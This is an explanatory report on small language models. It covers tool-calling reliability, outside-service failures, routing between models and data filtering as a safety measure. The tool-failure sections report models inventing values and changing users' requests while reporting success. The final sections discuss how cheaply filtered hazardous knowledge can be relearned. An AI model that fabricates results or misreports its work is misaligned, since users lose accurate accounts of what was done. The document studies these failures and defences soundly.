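Small differences in reliability matter much more in long tasks than in short ones. A model that gets 98 per cent of calls right gets five in a row right 90 per cent of the time, while one that gets 90 per cent right does so 59 per cent of the time. For 17 calls, the figures fall to 71 and 17 per cent.

The formula exaggerates because models notice and repair some mistakes, but longer tests give similar results. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets 127 tasks in five programs, such as reorganising a folder of files or managing changes to a software project. Models made an average of 17.4 tool calls per task. In September 2025 the best model, GPT-5, completed 52.6 per cent of the tasks, but only 33.9 per cent in all four of its attempts. Wu and colleagues left out open models with 100 billion parameters or fewer because they considered the test too hard for such models.

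Large models have improved quickly since then. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) gives June 2026 scores of 92.9 for GPT-5.5 and 81.1 for Moonshot's own model on a revised edition of the test. Small models can now be evaluated on the test too. The table compares Spark-X2.5-4B with the best large models, using the shorter tasks of MCP-Atlas, a test by the data company Scale AI, as a second measure.

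| Test | Tool calls per task | Spark-X2.5-4B | Best large model, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 3–6 | 54.6 | 83.6 |
| MCPMark | about 17 | 14.2 | 92.9 (revised edition) |

The two editions of MCPMark may differ in difficulty, so the second row isn't an exact comparison. But the change of edition is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 80 points. Other small models do no better on the original edition, where XHToken reports a score of 13.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

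Small models therefore begin to fall behind somewhere between tasks that need a few tool calls, with all the details supplied, and tasks in which the model has to keep track of what it has already done. But these were general models, and a specialist trained on one long procedure might do much better. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5 completed 76 per cent of the tasks in a database program but only 42 per cent in Notion, an online workspace. They suspect this is because developers can generate practice data more easily for a local database than for a remote service. If familiarity with a program matters this much to a large model, training a small model extensively on one program might help it too.

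How a company sets up a model also affects its performance. With poor settings, Gemma 4 E4B's average in the hardware test fell from 0.811 to 0.168. One cause was adding examples of correct calls to its instructions, which made it stop acting altogether in many tasks. Full descriptions of each tool reduced the rate of failed calls in every model. Anyone who compares a carefully trained specialist with a general model in its default state could easily mistake bad instructions for a lack of ability.

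Help with planning partly made up for the weakness. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 0.554 to 0.718 when Liparulo and Pierri had a 26-billion-parameter model divide each task into steps and check the plan, and left Llama to carry out the steps. Part of that score is therefore due to the larger model's work.

### Whose capability does an orchestrator show?

NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) puts a small model in charge of tools and other models. At each step of a problem, Orchestrator-8B, trained from Qwen3-8B, decides whether to search, run a program or call another model. The models it can call include GPT-5 and specialists in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers, low cost, speed and following users' preferences about which tools to use.

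On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the orchestrator scored 37.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 35.1. NVIDIA calculated that the orchestrator was also 2.5 times more efficient. The orchestrator has 8 billion parameters, but its system included GPT-5, so the result does not show that a model of that size can beat GPT-5 on its own.

The original Qwen3-8B scored below 10 per cent on the exam when its only tools were search and a program for running code. It scored about 30 per cent when the larger models were added as tools, before any special training, so most of the system's ability to answer the questions came from those models. NVIDIA's training added the last several points and produced most of the cost saving.

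The orchestrator is good at assigning work, which general models don't always do well. Large models given the same job tended to call the strongest model too often or to favour models from their own family. A fair test of this skill gives several orchestrators the same tools and compares their accuracy and cost. On such a test, a trained 8-billion-parameter model can match or beat much larger ones. It specialises in delegation, which may be a more bounded task than any of the problems it delegates.

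Unlike an orchestrator, FLyBy could ask larger models only short questions and had to solve the problem itself. If GPT-5 became unavailable, FLyBy could still reason on its own, while the orchestrator would have to rely on whichever models were left.

### Do general models overtake specialists?

The best-known argument for small specialists also comes from NVIDIA. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents use language models mostly for narrow, repetitive steps, such as extracting a date or writing a call in a fixed format. It counts a model as small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and every step an agent takes produces an example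 that can be used to train a small model to replace the large one. The paper estimates that small models could handle between 40 and 70 per cent of the model calls in three open-source agents. Nobody has tested these estimates by replacing the models and measuring how well the agents then work.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument for specialisation. They say people are good at the tasks that human survival required, rather than truly general. They also argue that any system with limited resources does better by concentrating them than by spreading them over everything, so researchers should aim for systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at particular important tasks. Huang and colleagues' small networks, in which common tasks crowded out rare ones, are an example of this competition for resources. The argument doesn't establish that specialists should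 be small, because learning a new task quickly may require a broad foundation, and most successful small specialists started from a general model.

The history of specialist models gives reason to doubt that they can match general ones. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on text that was about half financial. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan found that GPT-4, without special financial training, beat it on most of the tasks they compared. On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions about company reports, GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and BloombergGPT scored 43 per cent.

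For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training on code and added a hand-designed method for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. This specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points under the contest's rules. OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same problems with the same submission limit but without the hand-designed method. It scored 396, enough for a gold medal.

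Supporters of specialists can reply that neither of these models was small, and that both lost to newer models built with more computing power. Both cases show a specialist going out of date, but specialising still helped o1-ioi, which did better at programming than the ordinary o1. A company can also repeat the training whenever a better base model appears, and at $500 a run the finance agent would be cheap to replace.

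But the price of a training run doesn't include most of the work. Someone has to collect new examples when the software changes, write tests and check that the retrained model has no new faults. A general model improves without its customers doing any of this. A large provider can also keep its machines busy around the clock, while a company's own small model may sit idle all night. Belcak and colleagues accept that this could make a central general model cheaper in some cases.

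In the finance results, a 4-billion-parameter specialist beat Qwen3 235B, but Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 397B beat the specialist by 14 points. A firm that asks 50,000 such questions a month might still prefer the specialist, because Snorkel AI estimates that it would cut the cost by 90 per cent compared with the 235-billion-parameter model. But if an analyst loses half an hour to each wrong answer, 14 more errors in every hundred would quickly cancel the saving. The case for a specialist is strongest when the volume is high, the job changes slowly, mistakes cost little and ordinary software can catch most of them.

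### Passing on the hard requests

A company can use a small specialist alongside a general model. Google suggests that FunctionGemma could handle common commands on a phone and send more complex ones to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. How well this works depends on whether FunctionGemma forwards the right commands.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests a day, 900 routine and 100 hard. All the figures are invented. The specialist gets 98 per cent of routine requests right but only 30 per cent of hard ones. The general model gets 97 per cent of the routine ones and 90 per cent of the hard ones right. Each request costs 1 unit to run on the specialist and 20 on the general model. The specialist reads every request first, handles 90 per cent itself and passes the rest to the general model.

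If it passes on exactly the hard requests, the number of correct answers is

900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.90 = 882 + 90 = 972.

The general model alone would get 963 right. The combination is slightly more accurate and costs 3,000 units instead of 20,000.

Now suppose the specialist still passes on 100 requests, but 30 of them are routine and it keeps 30 hard ones for itself. The number of correct answers becomes

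870 × 0.98 + 30 × 0.97 + 70 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.30 ≈ 954.

The running cost and the 90 per cent share are the same as before, but the system is now less accurate than the general model alone. Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from hard requests that the specialist answered instead of passing on. Each of these lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.6, while each routine request passed on unnecessarily lowers it by only 0.01. The specialist can keep about 15 of the 100 hard requests before the system loses its advantage in accuracy.

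Counting errors equally understates the problem. Suppose a mistake on a routine request does 1 unit of harm, because the user asks again, and a mistake on a hard one does 50.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers | Running cost | Harm from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 37 | 20,000 | 527 |
| Specialist passes on all 100 hard requests | 28 | 3,000 | 518 |
| Specialist keeps 30 hard requests | 46 | 3,000 | 1,418 |
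| Specialist passes on 100 requests at random | 83 | 3,000 | 3,219 |
| Specialist alone | 88 | 1,000 | 3,518 |

Keeping 30 hard requests instead of passing them on raises the number of wrong answers by about two-thirds but nearly triples the harm. Passing requests on at random is hardly better than passing none on.

Thirty in a hundred is a plausible figure for a small model. Google publishes no error rates for FunctionGemma in this role, but the model card that Unsloth reproduces includes a related test, in which none of the available functions fits the request and the model should call none. FunctionGemma passed 73.7 per cent of the time before further training. In the hardware test, Gemma 4 E4B correctly took no action in 65 per cent of the tasks that called for none. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the 26-billion-parameter Gemma managed only 40 per cent.

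The company could make the specialist more cautious. If it passed 200 requests to the general model instead of 100, and these included 95 of the hard ones, the system would get about 968 right for 5,000 units, still a quarter of the general model's cost. Ordinary software can also forward any request for which the specialist's call fails, but it can't catch a valid call that does the wrong thing, such as paying the right amount to the wrong supplier.

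## How far can a model depend on outside services?

A specialist can pass its hard requests to a general model only while the general model is available. A cognitive core would call on outside services much more often, for facts as well as for help. Even rare service failures can spoil many long tasks.

If each call to a service succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a task of 10 calls succeeds 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a task of 30 calls succeeds 74 per cent of the time. If the model also writes 1 per cent of its calls incorrectly, the 30-call task succeeds only 55 per cent of the time.

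Retrying helps a great deal when faults are brief and unrelated. If 1 per cent of calls fail, the chance that two attempts both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the 30-call task succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time. But if the service is down for an hour, a second attempt ten seconds later fails too. The table shows how the chance of completing all 30 calls depends on the cause of the failures, with the failure rate held at 1 per cent.

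| Cause of the failed calls | No retry | One retry |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, unrelated faults | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| Half brief faults, half long outages, across 30 services | 74.0% | 85.9% |
| Long outages only, across 30 services | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Long outages of one service that handles every call | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last row looks best because all 30 calls succeed or fail together. But a service that is down 1 per cent of the time is down for about seven hours a month, during which the model completes no tasks.

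A second provider helps only if the same event doesn't stop both. In October 2025, a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for an Amazon database service disrupted Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia for most of a day, taking down many unrelated apps and websites. A company whose two search providers relied on those data centres could have lost both.

### How services fail

Outages and delays are the easiest failures to recognise. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time, can be mistaken for other errors. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classes a timeout or a temporary rate limit as something a retry can fix, and a suspended account as something it can't. A model can tell these apart only if the service's error message identifies the cause. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentProbe* that one commercial vendor reports a reached rate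 limit with error 400, which normally means that the request was badly written. A model that relies on the usual meaning of the error will rewrite a correct request when it only needed to wait.

Services also disappear. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) sent new calls to the APIs in ToolBench, the collection Jhandi and colleagues used to train their small model. Only 44.4 per cent succeeded. GPT-4 wrote the calls, so its mistakes may have caused some failures, but most failed calls went to APIs that were no longer available. When the researchers also switched off some of the working APIs, the models' scores fell considerably.

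More recent studies look at tool servers, programs that offer tools to models through the MCP standard. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 published servers at random and tried once to start each one. Of these, 48.8 per cent started, 13.3 per cent needed a password or key, and 37.5 per cent failed to start. These servers run on the user's own machine, so even local software may not work. Servers on the internet appear and disappear quickly. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 were unreachable about three days after researchers first confirmed them. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026), 5 of 15 advertised servers failed to connect or start.

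These figures cover everything people have published, including abandoned experiments, so a company that chooses its tools carefully should do better. Afsar tested 24 well-known servers in the same way, and 16 started.

Many faults last too long for a retry to succeed. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used a language model to sort 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of 1,774 tool-server projects. Nearly 14,000 described a failure whose duration the model could classify, and 91 per cent of these failures lasted until someone fixed the cause. Brief faults are surely more common than this suggests, because few people report an error that goes away by itself.

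A provider may also withdraw the version of a service that a program uses. This matters for small models that rely on larger ones, such as FLyBy. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected thousands of code changes in which developers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the model had been shut down, typically more than a month later. This figure may be somewhat high, because Kim found the changes partly by searching for words such as "shutdown" and for an error code that appears only after a model has been shut down. A late change also doesn't necessarily mean that the program broke. Two coders checked some of the late changes by hand and classed 40 per cent as repairs to a working product and 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a fault.

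Longer notice seems to help developers switch on time. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 per cent of the changes came late, compared with 13 per cent after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API. However, leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, and developers may have planned for that. Developers who had fine-tuned a withdrawn model had the most work, adding a median of 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for those who had only prompted it, because the new model lacked the old one's fine-tuning.

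If an outside service raises its prices, a model that depends on it will still work but may become too expensive to run. FLyBy learned when a query was worth sending based on the prices its developers used in training. If prices rose tenfold, it would probably send queries about as often as before until someone retrained it.

### Wrong answers that look right

The hardest failure to deal with is a response that looks normal but answers a different question. Li and colleagues give an example from a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. A search for the seniority "vp" at companies with "51,200" employees (the service's format for 51 to 200) found 28,417 people. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it found none. With the range written as "51-200", it found 160,884, the same number as with no range, because the service had ignored that condition. None of these responses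 included an error message.

The researchers sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When a rule, such as a list of permitted values, was in the service's machine-readable description, all 111 requests that broke it produced an error. When the rule was only in the written documentation, 44 of 61 such requests returned a misleading result with no error. The team works for Monid, which sells access to these services and publishes machine-readable descriptions of them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it has released a record of every call for others to check.

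Twelve language models then used some of these services for ordinary requests. When a request failed silently, the models detected the failure 12 per cent of the time and never repaired it. In 41 per cent of cases they answered that no matching records existed, and in 12 per cent they gave a made-up figure.

Public scientific databases have the same problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 of them with requests that contained plausible mistakes, such as misnaming a condition or asking for too many records per page. Eleven returned a misleading result without an error for at least one mistake, and the worst count was 691 times too high.

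For a small model, this is a more serious problem than an outage. A model that knows roughly how many companies or species there are may recognise an absurd total, but a cognitive core lacks much of that knowledge.

### What models do when a tool fails

When a tool call goes wrong, a model can retry it, switch to another tool, stop, or make up a result, but it first has to notice the problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 tasks in simulated programs, such as a travel-booking system, and made one tool call go wrong in most runs. The models treated the result as a problem 91.3 per cent of the time when the tool returned an error message, but only 58.8 per cent of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they spotted wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of the runs where the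 call had worked.

After a fault, the models called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12 to 22 per cent of runs, usually with changed arguments. Removing a tool did the most harm. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3 per cent of the time, but when a tool was removed, only 39.9 per cent of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run. Reasoning models changed their approach more often than ordinary versions from the same families, but they detected fewer faults and recovered no more often.

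Whether a model switches tools or stops depends partly on the software that runs it. Iannillo and colleagues compared three such programs. One drew up a new plan after each round, and its models mostly switched to another tool. With the other two, the models stopped using tools and wrote an answer more often than they tried again.

Stopping is safe only if the model admits that it failed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, with nine kinds of fault. They sorted the results of 2,100 runs into correct answers, invented answers (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact) and admitted failures.

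| Model | Invented | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

The models invented answers most often when a tool returned incomplete data. They did so in 38.3 per cent of those runs, compared with 15.3 per cent of runs where the system refused access to a file. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The models invented answers in only 7 per cent of runs where they had repeated a failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7 per cent where they had repeated it once or not at all. Most invented answers therefore seem to come from models that never noticed a problem.

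Some models also fail to report errors they encounter. In *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), models often responded to errors by changing the user's request to something they could do and then reporting success.

### Whether larger models cope better

The larger Llama model recovered more often than the smaller one and invented less, which suggests that size helps. Some of the smaller model's failures would have happened even with working tools, because small models do worse on tasks with several steps. But in another experiment, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the faulty tool returned. The 8-billion-parameter Llama invented an answer 37 per cent of the time when it received misleading partial data, and still did so 33 per cent of the time when it received a clear message that the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4 the figures were 25 per cent and zero.

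A stronger model is also better at getting round an obstacle such as a locked file, though this is useful only if the file was locked by mistake. When Kaynar and colleagues let the models change the permissions on a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent, while the small Llama's rose from zero to 4.2 per cent.

Iannillo and colleagues tested OpenAI's open models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters on 25 tasks and had another model mark the results out of 10. Faulty tools lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. The comparison is too uncertain to rule out a moderate advantage for either model, and neither is small by the standards of a cognitive core.

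Size seems to help least when a tool fails without reporting an error. Dip and colleagues asked models how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions, but the catalogue's software mishandled the conditions. Seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0 per cent of runs, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did little better, at 70.2 per cent. The catalogue returned only a total, so a model had no records to inspect and could find the fault only by sending more queries.

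### Measuring dependence

Removing the tools is the simplest test of dependence. A fuller one runs the same tasks under four conditions. Call the score *W* with working tools, *N* with no tools, *F* with faulty tools, and *R* with replacements that do the same job, such as another search engine or last night's copy of a database. Three useful ratios follow:

dependence = (W − N) / W

loss under faults = (W − F) / W

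replaceability = (R − N) / (W − N)

Suppose the factory's assistant answers 90 of 100 supplier questions correctly with its live database, 10 with no database, 45 when the database is faulty and 82 with last night's copy. Its dependence is 89 per cent, its loss under faults 50 per cent and its replaceability 90 per cent. If the owner needs at least 80 correct answers, the assistant is tool-dependent, but not dependent on one particular service, because the copy is good enough. The owner should also check how the assistant responded to the other 55 questions when the database was faulty. Little harm was done if it said it couldn't answer them, but if it invented 55 answers, the owner would be better off switching the assistant off.

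None of the published experiments below covers all four conditions, but together they give some idea of the first three.

| System and measure | Working | None | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell lookup model, supported claims in biographies | 31.9% | 12.8% | – |
| OpenAI's two open models, task score out of 10 | 8.08 | – | 3.23 |
| Kraishan's six models, runs reaching the expected state | 63.3% | 39.9% (one tool removed) | 59.2–60.4% |
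| Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model, correct answers | – | 19.5% | 12.5% (poor search) |

The Cornell model's dependence is 60 per cent. Pandey's model did worse with a poor search tool than with none, so a faulty tool can do more harm than a missing one. Faults seem to have reduced the performance of Kraishan's models only slightly, but the measure covers only the final state of the simulated program. A model that read a wrong balance and reported it to the user could still count as a success.

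Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, faults lowered scores by 97 per cent on a task that needed live data about games, but by only 19 per cent on unit conversion. In one run the larger model did all the conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request. Such a model can do without a unit converter, but it can't get live data from stored knowledge.

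The evidence is weakest on the effect of replacing one tool with another. The closest figures come from Lee and colleagues' tests of FLyBy, where training a model to search Wikipedia improved it only a fifth as much as training it to consult larger models. But the tests compared separately trained models, whereas a proper test would change a single model's tool without warning.

### Training a model on a fixed set of tools

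If a model reads the descriptions of its tools in its context, a developer can replace a tool by changing its description, but the descriptions take up space in every request. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, tried to train the descriptions into the model's weights instead. They used 23 industrial tools, for jobs such as reading sensors and creating work orders, and about 1,700 training examples. This cut the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128.

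The researchers scored the models' plans by how well the chosen tools matched those in a reference plan, with 1 as a perfect score. Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.47 with the descriptions and zero without them. After training, it scored about 0.64 without them. The untrained model had never practised these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that removing the descriptions helped. A trained model that also had the descriptions might do better still. The researchers used 30 test scenarios and did not measure how well the calls worked.

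A model that memorises a service's field names is harder to adapt than one that reads their descriptions. Suppose the company renames a field from `site` to `location`. A model that reads the descriptions sees the new name, but one that memorised the old name will keep using it until someone retrains it. It may not get an error, since many services ignore conditions they don't recognise.

Memorising a large set of tools can also leave a model with a shallow understanding of them. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) trained models, mostly with 4 billion parameters, to name the right tool out of about 47,000. On long, detailed requests like those in training, the right tool was among the models' top 50 choices more than 90 per cent of the time. On shorter requests, like those people actually write, this fell to between 27 and 44 per cent. An ordinary search over the tools'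 descriptions reached 55.6 per cent, and could find a new tool without retraining as soon as someone added its description.

*Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey and colleagues, 2025) limits the problem by dividing the work between two models. A large model plans and writes an instruction in plain English, and a small model that has memorised the tools' formats turns the instruction into a tool call. When a tool changes, the developer has to retrain only the small model. Adding a trained 4-billion-parameter model raised the success rate from 37 to 45 per cent on simulated shop tasks, but lowered it from 29 to 25 per cent on airline tasks.

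A developer can also leave the model alone and rename the tools. Small models often call tools by names that seem natural but don't exist. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a method that gives each tool the name most familiar to the model. This improved results by up to 17 per cent and removed 80 per cent of these naming errors. Software can translate the familiar names into the real ones, so when the service changes, the developer can update the translation without retraining the model. For a company whose tools change more than once or twice a year, this is probably the better choice.

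### Remedies

Retrying is easy and works well against brief faults. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed the same faults with and without a remedy. With retries, a Llama model, the weakest of the five they tested, handled 10 in 10 timeouts correctly, up from 3 in 10. Retrying didn't help with out-of-date data, which the model handled correctly only 3 or 4 times in 10 whatever the remedy. When asked for India's current population, it gave the 2011 census figure as current.

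A local copy of a tool protects against outages, rate limits, price rises and withdrawn versions. For *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled a local collection of tools for testing models. They began with 5,588 listed tool servers, left out those that needed keys for outside services, checked the rest by hand, and packaged 70 servers with 527 tools to run in one environment. The small number left suggests that a user who insists on independence might give up many tools, although the researchers also removed some for poor quality. Some of the remaining tools fetch news or share prices, so they still depend on outside data even when the software runs locally.

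Local copies therefore work better for a cognitive core's general knowledge than for the live data it uses. A month-old encyclopedia or company register is nearly as good as today's, and the Cornell model's database would fit on a laptop.

A cache stores the responses to earlier calls and reuses them. It needs less space than a full copy, but it can answer only requests that someone has made before. Guo and colleagues made ToolBench usable again with a cache of about 165,000 responses. If the cache had no answer, their software called the real service, and if that failed, GPT-4 made up a plausible response. Made-up responses are reasonable in a test of whether models can use tools, but in ordinary use they would give the user invented data. A cache should also show the date of each response, since a model can't recognise old data without one.

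Fallbacks keep a system running at a lower standard when an outside service fails. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a system that normally searches for the few tools relevant to a request. If the search service is down, the system puts the full list of tools into the model's context and records how often this happens. Without that record, a fallback that works well could hide a failure in the main service for weeks.

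Switching to another large model takes more preparation. In Kim's study, only about 3 per cent of the code changes were in programs that already had a layer for switching between models, and most of those changes still came after the shutdown. Replacement models sometimes rejected settings that the old model had accepted. Poor error handling can also make a fallback fail silently. In one program, the feature that identified animal breeds kept running after its model was shut down, and returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A company that relies on a fallback should run its usual tests on it in advance.

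If no good substitute exists, the system should stop and report why. Asking the model to do this helps only a little. Kaynar and colleagues told their models to report missing data and never to invent a value, which reduced invented answers from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent but did not help when the data was incomplete. Kraishan told two models to check every result, and they detected no more wrong values than before.

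Software can do better by checking the result itself. Suppose the factory's assistant asks how many suppliers in Leeds are active. Dip and colleagues' software would also ask how many in Leeds are not active, and how many there are in Leeds altogether. The first two numbers should add up to the third:

active in Leeds + not active in Leeds = all in Leeds.

If the database ignores the condition about being active, it might return 40 for all three questions, even though the active and inactive counts should add up to the total. When the software warned the models of such a failure, 70.1 per cent of their answers were still wrong, compared with 74.0 per cent without the warning. Also telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 per cent. When the software withheld the suspect number, only 1.7 per cent were wrong, and the models did as well as before when nothing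 was broken.

The drawback is that the system often gives no answer. When a quarter of tasks meet a silent fault, Dip and colleagues' system answers 67 per cent of all tasks, and 3.3 per cent of those answers are wrong, compared with about 25 per cent without the check. The check also works only for queries with a relationship to test, such as counts and filtered lists. In trials on real databases, where the researchers had altered the name of one condition in the documentation, 21.3 per cent of answers were still wrong with the check, compared with 89.8 per cent without it.

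When a model stops partway through a task, its message should say what it has already done. A model that stops after 12 of 30 payments should list the 12 it made, so that nobody reruns the whole task and pays those suppliers twice.

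## Is a model with little knowledge in its weights less dangerous?

A model that can't do its job without outside services may also be less useful to someone who wants to do harm. The argument is that serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, takes specialised knowledge. A small model, or one whose developer kept the subject out of its training data, lacks that knowledge, so it can't give much help.

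The argument also holds only if nobody can supply the missing knowledge by retraining the model or connecting it to a search engine. It applies better to a cognitive core than to a specialist, which may store exactly the knowledge needed to cause harm. Protein language models, for example, learn from amino acid sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, point out that these models are smaller than the leading general models and that developers usually publish their weights. They also warn that someone could misuse the models to help design new pathogens.

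### Harm that takes little expertise

Fraud and disinformation depend much more on fluent writing than on rare facts. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to repeat real campaigns, including a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri divided each campaign into the texts, images and voice recordings it required, and measured how much work a graphics processor had to do to generate them. Ten older processors, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of the campaigns.

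This shows that the computing power is cheap, but not that the output would fool anyone, and Puri accepts that the evidence on that point is incomplete. However, in an experiment that Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. The premise about specialised knowledge is therefore reasonable for biological weapons but fails for harms that mainly require cheap, convincing text.

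### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Data filtering removes documents on a chosen subject before a model trains on them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then measured the models' knowledge with a public set of questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

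Their software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version differed in the last phase of training, where a small language model checked the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9 per cent to about 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

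Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the models never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

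Filters can also remove single words and phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. When they instead removed individual medical tokens from all documents, including those on other subjects, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. A developer who wants a model to know very little about one subject therefore doesn't need to make the model small.

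Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) instead added small removable modules to a network and directed most of what the network learned about each sensitive field into that field's module. They did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters. With a module removed, the model performed much like one that had never trained on that field. It also resisted retraining on half a million tokens about as well as a filtered model.

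Filtering training data works less well on some kinds of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that filtering can durably keep a model from learning whole fields of science or engineering, but not narrower scientific topics or tendencies such as abusive language. It also cites a study in which one version of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

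### How cheaply a model can relearn

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either.

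Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing time for a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable training data. Their harmless stand-in data and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data would probably be harder to put together.

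Filtering training data gives little protection if the removed data is still available. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected how they performed on other proteins. Training the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79.

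*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) helps to explain why relearning is so easy. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. When these models first faced a check, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the player's move in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks still gave too much probability to illegal moves, but they had learned from positions without check which legal replies were good.

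In a related experiment, the models could see replies to check but got no training signal from them. When Marosi and Antal restored the signal, the models learned the rule with less than 1 per cent of the tokens that a new model needed, or up to 7.5 per cent counting a short warm-up. Models that had improved more in general needed less data. A 7-billion-parameter language model also learned from little data after being trained with 97 per cent of the documents on the programming language Rust removed. It predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. It closed half of this gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

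As models improve, filtering a subject out of their training data leaves them further behind on it, but they also need less data to catch up. Marosi and Antal note that the 300 million tokens used in O'Brien and colleagues' test were 0.055 per cent of those models' pretraining data. A longer attack may well have succeeded.

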